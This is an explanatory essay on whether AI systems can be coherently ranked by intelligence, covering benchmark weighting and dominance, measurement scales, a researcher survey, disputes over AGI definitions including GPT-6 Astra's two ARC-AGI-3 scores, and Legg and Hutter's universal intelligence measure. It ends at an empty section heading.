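# Can "more intelligent AI" be defined when people disagree about intelligence?

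## What it takes for "more intelligent" to be coherent

People often sum up differences in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do by calling one system more intelligent than another, but they don't share a definition of intelligence. Some mean skill at hard academic problems, others mean the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task quickly, and others mean little more than usefulness at ordinary work. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), a post on the blog of MIT's Poggio Lab, includes how to tell which of two AI models is more intelligent in its list of questions that still lack a good answer.

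People can disagree about what a word means and still use it to make meaningful comparisons. For example, people who argue about what makes a good restaurant can still agree that some restaurants are worse than others. Whether the same is true of intelligence depends on what we expect of a "coherent" comparison, and we might expect at least four things.

### Four senses of "coherent"

A comparison is consistent if it contains no cycles. If system A ranks above B, and B above C, then C must not rank above A. Football results often contain such cycles, which is why leagues rank teams by points.

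A comparison is complete if it ranks every pair of systems, either with one higher or with both equal. It is non-arbitrary if the result does not depend on a choice that someone could just as reasonably have made differently, such as giving mathematics twice the weight of coding. It is shareable if people with different aims can all accept it.

A definition can pass some of these tests and fail others. Defining "more intelligent" as "having a name that comes earlier in the alphabet" would give a consistent and complete comparison, but nobody would want it. "Better at everything anyone cares about" is consistent, and people with very different aims could accept it, but it leaves most close contests undecided. People can also share an arbitrary rule, as drivers in one country do about which side of the road to use, and fail to agree on a well-justified one. For example, a hospital may have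 excellent reasons for its ranking of AI systems and still have no way to persuade a law firm to adopt it.

These tests apply to the comparison that a definition yields, but we can also judge the definition itself. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) does this with four criteria based on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for clarifying concepts. They include exactness and similarity to the concept that people started with. The alphabetical definition is very exact but bears almost no resemblance to that concept.

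A comparison also has to be made in some particular respect. For example, one career can pay better than another while neither is clearly more meaningful. Philosophers often write this as "A is compared with B with respect to V", and some think a comparison without a V makes no sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Much of the disagreement over "more intelligent" is about what V should be.

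### Orders, dominance and weights

A total order ranks every pair as higher, lower or equal, without cycles. Ranking pupils by height gives a total order. A partial order also has no cycles, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Ordering cardboard boxes by which fits inside which gives a partial order, because a small box fits inside a big one, but a long flat box and a short tall box may not fit inside each other. Being incomplete does not make a partial order inconsistent or defective.

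Partial orders come up when several things matter at once. One flat dominates another if it is at least as good on every point and better on at least one, for instance if it is cheaper, larger and just as close to work. Someone choosing between those two flats does not have to decide how much rent matters compared with space. If the larger flat costs more, neither dominates, and the person needs a weighting, which sets how much each point counts towards the overall judgement, as when a course grade counts the exam for 60% and the essays for 40%.

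For AI systems, the points considered are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score each system. Researchers most often combine the scores with a weighted sum, multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results, with weights that total 1. Given any two sums, either one is higher or they are equal, so a weighted sum always gives a total order. This makes completeness easy to achieve, but the method requires choosing weights, which someone else may reject.

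### Why comparing is easier than measuring

The usual classification of measurement scales, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946, sorts them by how much information their numbers carry. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The Mohs scale rates the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but the gaps and ratios between those numbers have no significance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale adds a true zero. Length has one, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

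By the standard test, a claim suits a scale if it stays true under every rescaling the scale allows. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) shows how averages fail this test on an ordinal scale. A group of minerals with hardness 2, 3 and 4 has the same average, 3, as a group with hardness 3, 3 and 3. Replacing each number *n* with 2 to the power *n* keeps the minerals in the same order, but the averages become 9.3 and 8, so the first group looks harder.

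Larroulet Philippi also thinks the split between ordinal and interval scales is too crude. A researcher may not know that the gaps on a scale are equal but still know that no gap is three or more times as large as any other. That knowledge rules out many rescalings and so permits inferences that the textbook rule forbids. AI scores may well fall between the two kinds of scale, though how far they support claims about distances between scores is a separate dispute.

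People can therefore compare things they cannot measure. Most of us can say which of two friends is funnier, even though there is no unit of funniness. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns against concluding that things cannot be compared because they share no common unit, since ranking them doesn't require one. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, calls comparison more fundamental than measurement for a similar reason, and adds that a comparison may cover only some pairs.

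The reverse mistake is to assume that numbers imply a measurement. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, notes that one can assign numbers to any finite ranking without ties so that their sizes match the order. A leaderboard with a score beside each model may therefore contain no information beyond the models' order.

### Three systems and two weightings

In an invented example, three systems take tests in mathematical proofs, customer support and coding. A mathematician weights the tests 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while a call centre manager prefers 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

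| System | Proofs | Customer support | Coding | Mathematician's total | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 72 | 52 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 44 | 36 |

The mathematician ranks A above B by 72 to 61, and the manager ranks B above A by 65 to 52. Neither has made an error. In general, A's lead over B is 30 times the weight on proofs, minus 30 times the weight on customer support, minus 5 times the weight on coding. If the weight on coding stays at 0.2, A leads whenever the weight on proofs is more than about 0.42.

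C loses to both A and B under any positive weights, because each of them beats it on all three tests. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove more generally that one option scores at least as high as another under every possible weighting if and only if it does at least as well on every dimension. If it does at least as well on every dimension, its weighted sum must be at least as high. Conversely, the possible weightings include those that put all the weight on a single dimension, so an option that scores at least as high under every weighting must do at least as well on each dimension.

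So two of the three comparisons, A over C and B over C, hold despite the disagreement. They also hold if the proofs test gives only an ordinal scale. Rescaling its results from 90, 60 and 50 to 62, 60 and 50 preserves the order on proofs but lowers the mathematician's total for A to 55.2, below B's 61. C still comes last. Foster and colleagues point out that dominance holds even when the scores are merely ordinal and share no common unit.

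The undecided pair, A and B, is not tied. If the two were exactly equal, adding one point to each of A's scores would make A better than B, yet the mathematician and the manager would still disagree. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they use it to argue that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reject the argument because they hold that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things must be "at least as good as" the other. Others hold that such cases show only that the words are vague. On any of these accounts, we cannot tell from the three scores alone whether A or B is ahead.

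Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on which tests are included. B is narrowly ahead on the original three tests, by 61.7 to 60. If the testers add a second proofs benchmark on which every system scores exactly as it did on the first, A leads by 67.5 to 61.25, although no system has changed. The second benchmark counts the same ability twice, so the choice of tests acts as a hidden weighting.

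People who only partly agree on the weights can still agree on how A and B rank. Seth and McGillivray consider people who agree only on the smallest and largest weight each component may get, and ask which comparisons hold for every weighting within those limits. If the mathematician and the manager agreed that proofs deserve at least 0.5 and customer support at most 0.3, A would beat B under every such weighting. Foster and colleagues also measure how uncertain the weights can be before a ranking might reverse. They divide the leading system's lead under the starting weights by the sum of that lead and the largest lead the other system could have under any weighting. For the mathematician this is 11 divided by 41, or about 0.27, which means she could let anyone else set about 27% of her weighting without B overtaking A.

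Whether one system dominates another depends on which tests are included. If we add a translation test on which C beats both rivals, neither of them dominates C any longer. Longer lists make dominance rarer, so people who want it to rank many pairs of systems must first agree on which tests to leave out.

### How often real rankings survive

Foster and colleagues counted how many real comparisons are like A against C and how many are like A against B, using the Human Development Index, which in its older form averaged health, education and living standards with equal weights. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, the ranking of 69.7% of all pairs held under every weighting, but this was true of only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries. The size of a lead did not reliably show whether it would hold. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and was ahead on all three dimensions, while Ireland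 led Canada by the same 0.006 but trailed it on health.

Rankings of AI models can also agree closely overall but disagree about particular models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compares its ranking of 603 model configurations with the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The two have a rank correlation of 0.970, where 1 would be a perfect match, and both put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first. But *Balance of Benchmarks* ranks Muse Spark 1.3 third and Claude Opus 5 sixth, each at its maximum setting, while the Intelligence Index reverses those positions. The high overall correlation therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between those two models.

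Changing the weights can also change which model ranks first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard of 4,576 language models that the company Hugging Face ranked on six benchmarks. When they drew the weights at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights came 441st on the mathematics benchmark. Two of the six benchmarks gave nearly the same ranking, so the leaderboard counted one ability twice, as in the duplicate proofs test example.

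Other rankings hold up better. *HandWorldBench* (2026), which tests AI models that simulate hands at work, let the weight of each of its six categories vary between one twelfth and one quarter. The top model stayed first, and 47 of the 55 pairs of models kept their order under all the weightings, with the changes coming in the middle of the ranking. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to have the best model, found many fragile comparisons across ten benchmarks but fairly stable rankings on two language-model benchmarks, HELM MMLU and LiveBench. It suggests that the top language models are built alike. The parts of a test may also be alike. Sha and Zhao found that fourteen subjects in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark related to HELM MMLU, ranked models in almost the same way, from biology to economics, so changing the weights of those subjects would make little difference to the overall ranking.

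Many pairs of systems are easy to rank by intelligence, but the hard pairs often include the ones people most want to settle, so the evidence so far favours neither trusting a single ranking nor dismissing all rankings. There are five competing views on how to treat the hard pairs. The most ambitious is that one mathematical measure covers every possible agent and so ranks any two of them. A more empirical view is that one common factor lies behind scores on many different tests, so a single number can summarise them. Others think that intelligence is relative, and that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning only once someone has stated a range of tasks. Sceptics think there is no single ranking, only profiles of separate abilities that people may order as they please. The fifth view is that a rough comparison is enough for large gaps, even if nobody can rank the close cases.

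## How people disagree about intelligence, and what they want the word for

The mathematician and the call centre manager disagreed only about how much each test should count. Arguments about real AI systems usually mix several disagreements. It helps to separate them, because evidence can settle only some of them.

Suppose more people join the argument over systems A and B. One says that A only repeats proofs it saw in training. That is a factual disagreement, which the testers could settle by asking A for proofs that nobody has published. Another accepts every score but says that solving familiar kinds of problem is only expertise, and that intelligence means coping with something new. She disagrees about the meaning of the word, so better scores on the same tests won't persuade her. The mathematician and the manager disagree about weights because they have different purposes, and each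 would probably adopt the other's weights if they swapped jobs.

Two people who disagree about whether a system is intelligent can test whether their dispute is about meaning by describing what the system can do without using the word. If they find nothing left to argue about, they were arguing about the word. Such arguments can still matter, because people write words like "intelligence" into laws and contracts.

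*Defining Intelligence*, a paper that draws on the psychology of human testing, concludes that the evidence so far supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. Someone could accept that conclusion and still use the same test scores to choose a model.

### What researchers say they mean

The best evidence on how researchers use the word comes from a survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they collected 303 complete responses from researchers in fields including machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and cognitive science. They drew ten criteria from a list of 72 published definitions and other literature, explained each in one line, and asked respondents which ones were relevant to their own use of "intelligence". They also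 asked which ones were lacking in current systems, meaning those built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar problems | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
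| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

The respondents agreed more than one might expect. More than four in five chose each of the top three criteria, and Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between research fields, occupations or regions. Responses differed by career stage only for the two least popular criteria.

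They agreed much less about whether the systems of the time were intelligent. Overall, 29% said yes, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, compared with 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 23% of senior researchers. Around 45% of respondents in cognitive science did so, and 14% in computational linguistics. Only 16.2% of respondents were trying to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely than the rest to think it already existed.

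People with such similar criteria may have reached such different verdicts because they disagreed about the facts, such as how well ChatGPT reasons. But a student and a professor could also both choose "reasoning" when the student means getting logic problems right and the professor means getting them right by valid steps. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure respondents understood each criterion in the same way.

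Researchers who chose the same criterion may also give it different weights. The survey therefore shows that they largely agree on which criteria belong on the list, but it didn't ask them to judge which of two systems is more intelligent, so it doesn't show whether they would agree on that.

Several respondents objected to the yes-or-no format because they thought intelligence came in degrees. One wrote that LLMs were more intelligent than earlier systems in breadth of knowledge and grasp of language, but that no threshold separated the intelligent from the unintelligent. Another thought it abhorrent to rank people or other beings by intelligence. Most respondents (62%) believed that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Only 37% supported the most popular kind of test, which checks how systems handle material unlike their training data.

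The respondents volunteered, and most were academics working in Europe or North America, so they may not represent researchers elsewhere or in industry. They also answered before the large advances of 2025 and 2026, so the 29% reflects their opinion of older systems, and the same people might answer differently today. The agreement on criteria is less likely to be out of date, because it doesn't depend on what any particular model can do.

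### What testers value and what the tested value

People from different cultures may disagree more about intelligence than researchers who read the same journals do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan describes IQ tests as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Many schoolchildren now learn calculus or programming, which almost nobody could do a few hundred years ago. Lupyan doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than adults of the past, who put their effort into things like growing food.

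The best-known example comes from research among the Kpelle people of Liberia, which the psychologists Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and colleagues published in 1971 as *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*. In one task, they asked people to group familiar objects that belonged together. Psychologists usually treated sorting by category, with foods in one pile and tools in another, as the more advanced answer. Kpelle adults often grouped them by use instead, for example putting a knife with an orange because the knife cuts it.

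In the often-retold story, participants said that a wise person would sort the objects this way. When an exasperated researcher finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into separate piles of foods and tools.

The story is less well documented than its fame suggests. Glick told it as an anecdote, not as a measured result, in a short passage of a 1975 review chapter. It can't show how many Kpelle people held this view of wisdom. But if it happened as Glick described, at least some participants could sort by category and thought doing so was silly. A researcher who recorded only their first answer would have mistaken a difference in values for a difference in ability.

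### What definitions of AGI are for

Much of the current argument about machine intelligence concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad, human-level ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research. So even early on, people used the term partly to argue about what the field should do.

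Companies have since defined AGI to suit their own purposes. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This suits OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, since the effects on people will depend heavily on which jobs machines can do. But it is an odd measure of intelligence. A system that could prove any theorem but do little else would not qualify, and the definition weights work by its economic value, which changes with prices and wages.

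In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind who wanted a way to grade AI systems proposed six levels, from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" up to "Superhuman", and separated narrow systems from general ones. They graded systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They put ChatGPT at the "Emerging" level because it did as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. But as Scientific American pointed out, they did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general. Anyone who applies the levels has to make those choices, which determine how much each ability counts.

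Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he writes about "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He wanted to estimate how quickly AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. The number of copies matters a great deal for that estimate, although it doesn't measure how intelligent each copy is.

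Definitions can also differ widely in how much ability they require. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By most other definitions, an AI system with that limitation would not be AGI.

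Definitions of AGI had the most direct financial consequences in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner since 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from start to end. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a more precise definition than the charter's. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. Such a test could have been applied using financial accounts, but a price war between AI companies might have delayed AGI under this definition without making any system less able.

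Microsoft (2025) later announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. The two companies therefore had financial reasons to prefer different definitions.

That arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce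 AGI.

The companies needed to know when certain obligations would end, and a calendar date settled that without anyone having to define intelligence. Governments may not find such an easy substitute. Mitchell points out that the definition of AGI could change how officials apply a policy that refers to it.

### An exchange in Nature

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego claimed in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), compares LLMs with individual people. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the university, reports that they look for ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each.

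Much of their case removes requirements for intelligence. They argue that a machine needn't know everything, because no person does, and that its errors don't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories and biases too. Their evidence that intelligence doesn't require much bodily movement is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then sort the evidence for intelligence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They say leading models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

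In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that doing well on tests is not the same as being generally intelligent. Companies can train models on the tests or on similar material. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly used conversational tricks to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. They also cite medical studies in which models gave correct answers when essential information was missing, yet became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

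Their other main objection is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had not seen before. Few of us would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study of how humans and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources, the two often reached the same rating but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people tended to hesitate, while the models' judgments remained confident.

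Part of this exchange is about the meaning of "intelligence", so more test results of the same sort would not bring the two sides to agreement. Even if they agreed on every result, Chen and colleagues could still say that such broad competence is what we mean by general intelligence, and their critics could ask whether the right kind of process produced it.

They also disagree about who changed the meaning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, citing Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that others have since weakened the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. For example,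 chess began to seem less important to intelligence after a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Both complaints have some merit, because the standard has risen for some abilities and fallen for others. People now expect more of machines in mathematics and conversation. But in 1970 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky also expected an intelligent machine to be able to grease a car, and Mitchell says common definitions of AGI dropped physical skills once it became clear that machines would keep struggling with them.

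The rest of the exchange is about facts that researchers can test, mainly how reliable the models are and how well they handle unfamiliar problems. Some of the evidence in the reply doesn't help much. The reply cites an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption by businesses could keep that number small even if the models were very able. It also relies on job studies from 2023, which are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

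A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes the question itself and notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because people have attached conditions to AGI that they don't attach to general intelligence in a person. For instance, OpenAI requires AGI to be highly autonomous, while Chen and colleagues say that autonomy does not contribute to intelligence. An LLM could therefore have general intelligence in their sense without being AGI in OpenAI's.

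### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The argument resumed on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Much of the coverage focused on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains, the test puts an AI system into a simple game it has never seen and gives it no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the games.

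ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with another harness called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

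The adapter also cut the cost of the run from $26,000 to $19,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, when both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the company's software kept the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations. A test that discards a model's reasoning may well underestimate what customers can do with the model.

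There is also a good case for the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. If each company's model runs on different software, a higher score may come from the software rather than the model. Many reports at the launch caused confusion by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness and Astra had not. TNW admits that it made this comparison too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

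People can accept both of Astra's scores and still disagree about which one to use, because the answer depends on what they want to compare. A business that will run Astra on OpenAI's software has reason to care about the 99.9%, while a researcher comparing models from several companies needs them all tested under the same conditions. Cycling has a similar problem when someone breaks a record on a faster bike, since we might want to know either how fast anyone has ever gone or who the better cyclist is.

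Neither score settles the separate dispute over whether Astra is AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. TNW reports that ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. According to Business Standard, this is because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

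OpenAI's charter still defines AGI, but the company's launch evidence did not show that Astra met the definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left out results from GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Puzzles and mathematics problems are weak evidence for a claim about most economically valuable work, though the omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly on GDPval.

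Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the *Nature* reply, disagreed with Brockman about both facts and meaning. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the model's new abilities are, and he expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Further testing can show whether he is right. When Huang again said that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang gave no definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and said Astra met one or two of the points. Someone who rejects that definition could accept all of his factual claims and still call Astra AGI.

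These arguments are mostly about whether a system has passed a threshold, and people can disagree about a threshold without disagreeing about a comparison. We can argue over how tall someone has to be to count as tall and still agree about which of two people is taller. Marcus denies that Astra is AGI but thinks it is probably a genuine advance, and someone who believes AGI arrived years ago could agree that it is an advance. It is harder to say which system is more intelligent when people disagree about weights and purposes, as the mathematician and the manager do.

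## The view that one measure covers every possible agent

The mathematician and the call centre manager each chose weights to suit their own work. Someone who wants a ranking that favours neither of them could test systems on every task that a computer could set and weight the tasks by a mathematical rule. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed this idea in the 2000s. Their measure, universal intelligence, gives a number to every possible agent, including a fly, a chess program and a machine nobody has built yet, and so ranks them all in a total order.

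### From seventy definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own. Most describe an agent dealing with its surroundings, and many connect intelligence with achieving goals and adapting to new situations. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

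The sentence doesn't mention reasoning, planning or memory, although many of the definitions do. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) say they see intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and that abilities humans lack might have the same effect. They also leave out efficiency. Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, but Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat solved problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain.

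The survey therefore shows that Legg and Hutter's definition is mainstream, but not that people like Wang are wrong. Legg and Hutter accept that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct.

### How an agent earns its score

Legg and Hutter turn the sentence into mathematics by describing every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, then sees the coins and gets a reward of 1 if it was right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an agent that keeps count of the results will do better if the coins are biased.

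The agent learns its goal through reward. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) compares this to training an animal. We can't explain a trick to a dog, but we can give it a treat when it gets the trick right. Similarly, the agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

An agent's success also depends on how long we watch it. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time limit, so they count only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Some of these give their reward early, which favours quick learners, while others give it late, which favours patient ones. Deciding how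 much each environment counts therefore also means deciding how much to favour speed over patience.

The measure ignores how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it did well enough in enough environments. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires the right kind of process, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do, will disagree.

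### Weights from simplicity

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour, or the probabilities of that behaviour, a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long string of coin flips usually has high complexity, because the shortest way to produce it is to write it out.

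They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. If a test question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. Almost nobody would answer 58, and an agent that made such guesses would do badly in simple environments.

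The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one has 1/2,048. The Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards for all computable environments.

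Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it plays chess very well but fails at almost everything else. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards, and mostly repeats the best ones, scores higher than both. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank.

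### What happens to conflicting goals

In the formula, goals are part of the environments. One environment might reward an agent for correct proofs and another for satisfied customers. The sum includes both, and an environment gets more weight the shorter the program that describes it. Since the weights depend on nothing else, nobody has to decide whether proofs or customers matter more.

This works even for opposite goals. A program that rewards an agent for annoying customers need only be slightly longer than one that rewards it for pleasing them, because it can run the same simulation and reverse the rewards. The two environments therefore have similar weights. An agent that works out what earns reward can do well in both, but one that always pleases customers will do badly when annoying them is rewarded.

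The mathematician and the manager could both accept that intelligence means this kind of flexibility. The manager might still buy the less flexible agent, since she will never want her customers annoyed. So even if the measure settles what "more intelligent" means, it doesn't determine which system people with different purposes should choose.

### The same agents in another language

The weights depend on which programming language we choose, because the length of a program depends on the language we write it in. For example, a chess program would be very short in a language with a built-in command for playing chess.

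In a simplified case with two agents, X and Y, only two environments matter. In the first language, environment 1 has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, and environment 2 has a two-bit program and a weight of 1/4. The second language swaps the program lengths and therefore the weights.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
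|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

X is more intelligent in the first language and Y in the second, although neither agent has changed. X ranks higher whenever environment 1 has more than 1.6 times the weight of environment 2, so the choice of language determines which agent ranks higher, just as the mathematician's and manager's choice of weights does.

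The technical version of a language here is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can. Legg and Hutter call the one they use to measure complexity the reference machine. Researchers often treat the choice of machine as unimportant, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator. Switching machines can't increase the complexity of anything by more than the length of the translator. *Realism about the external world* (2026) likewise states that the probabilities two machines assign to a string never differ by more than a fixed factor.

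That factor can be enormous, however. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines tossing a coin a million times and writing down the results. On an ordinary machine, random input has about a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of producing that exact string. Müller describes another machine that prints the string whenever its input is 0, and otherwise drops the first digit and behaves like the ordinary machine. This machine is just as universal, but its chance of producing the string is more than a half.

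A small factor can reverse a ranking. In the example of X and Y, the length of each program changed by a single bit.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

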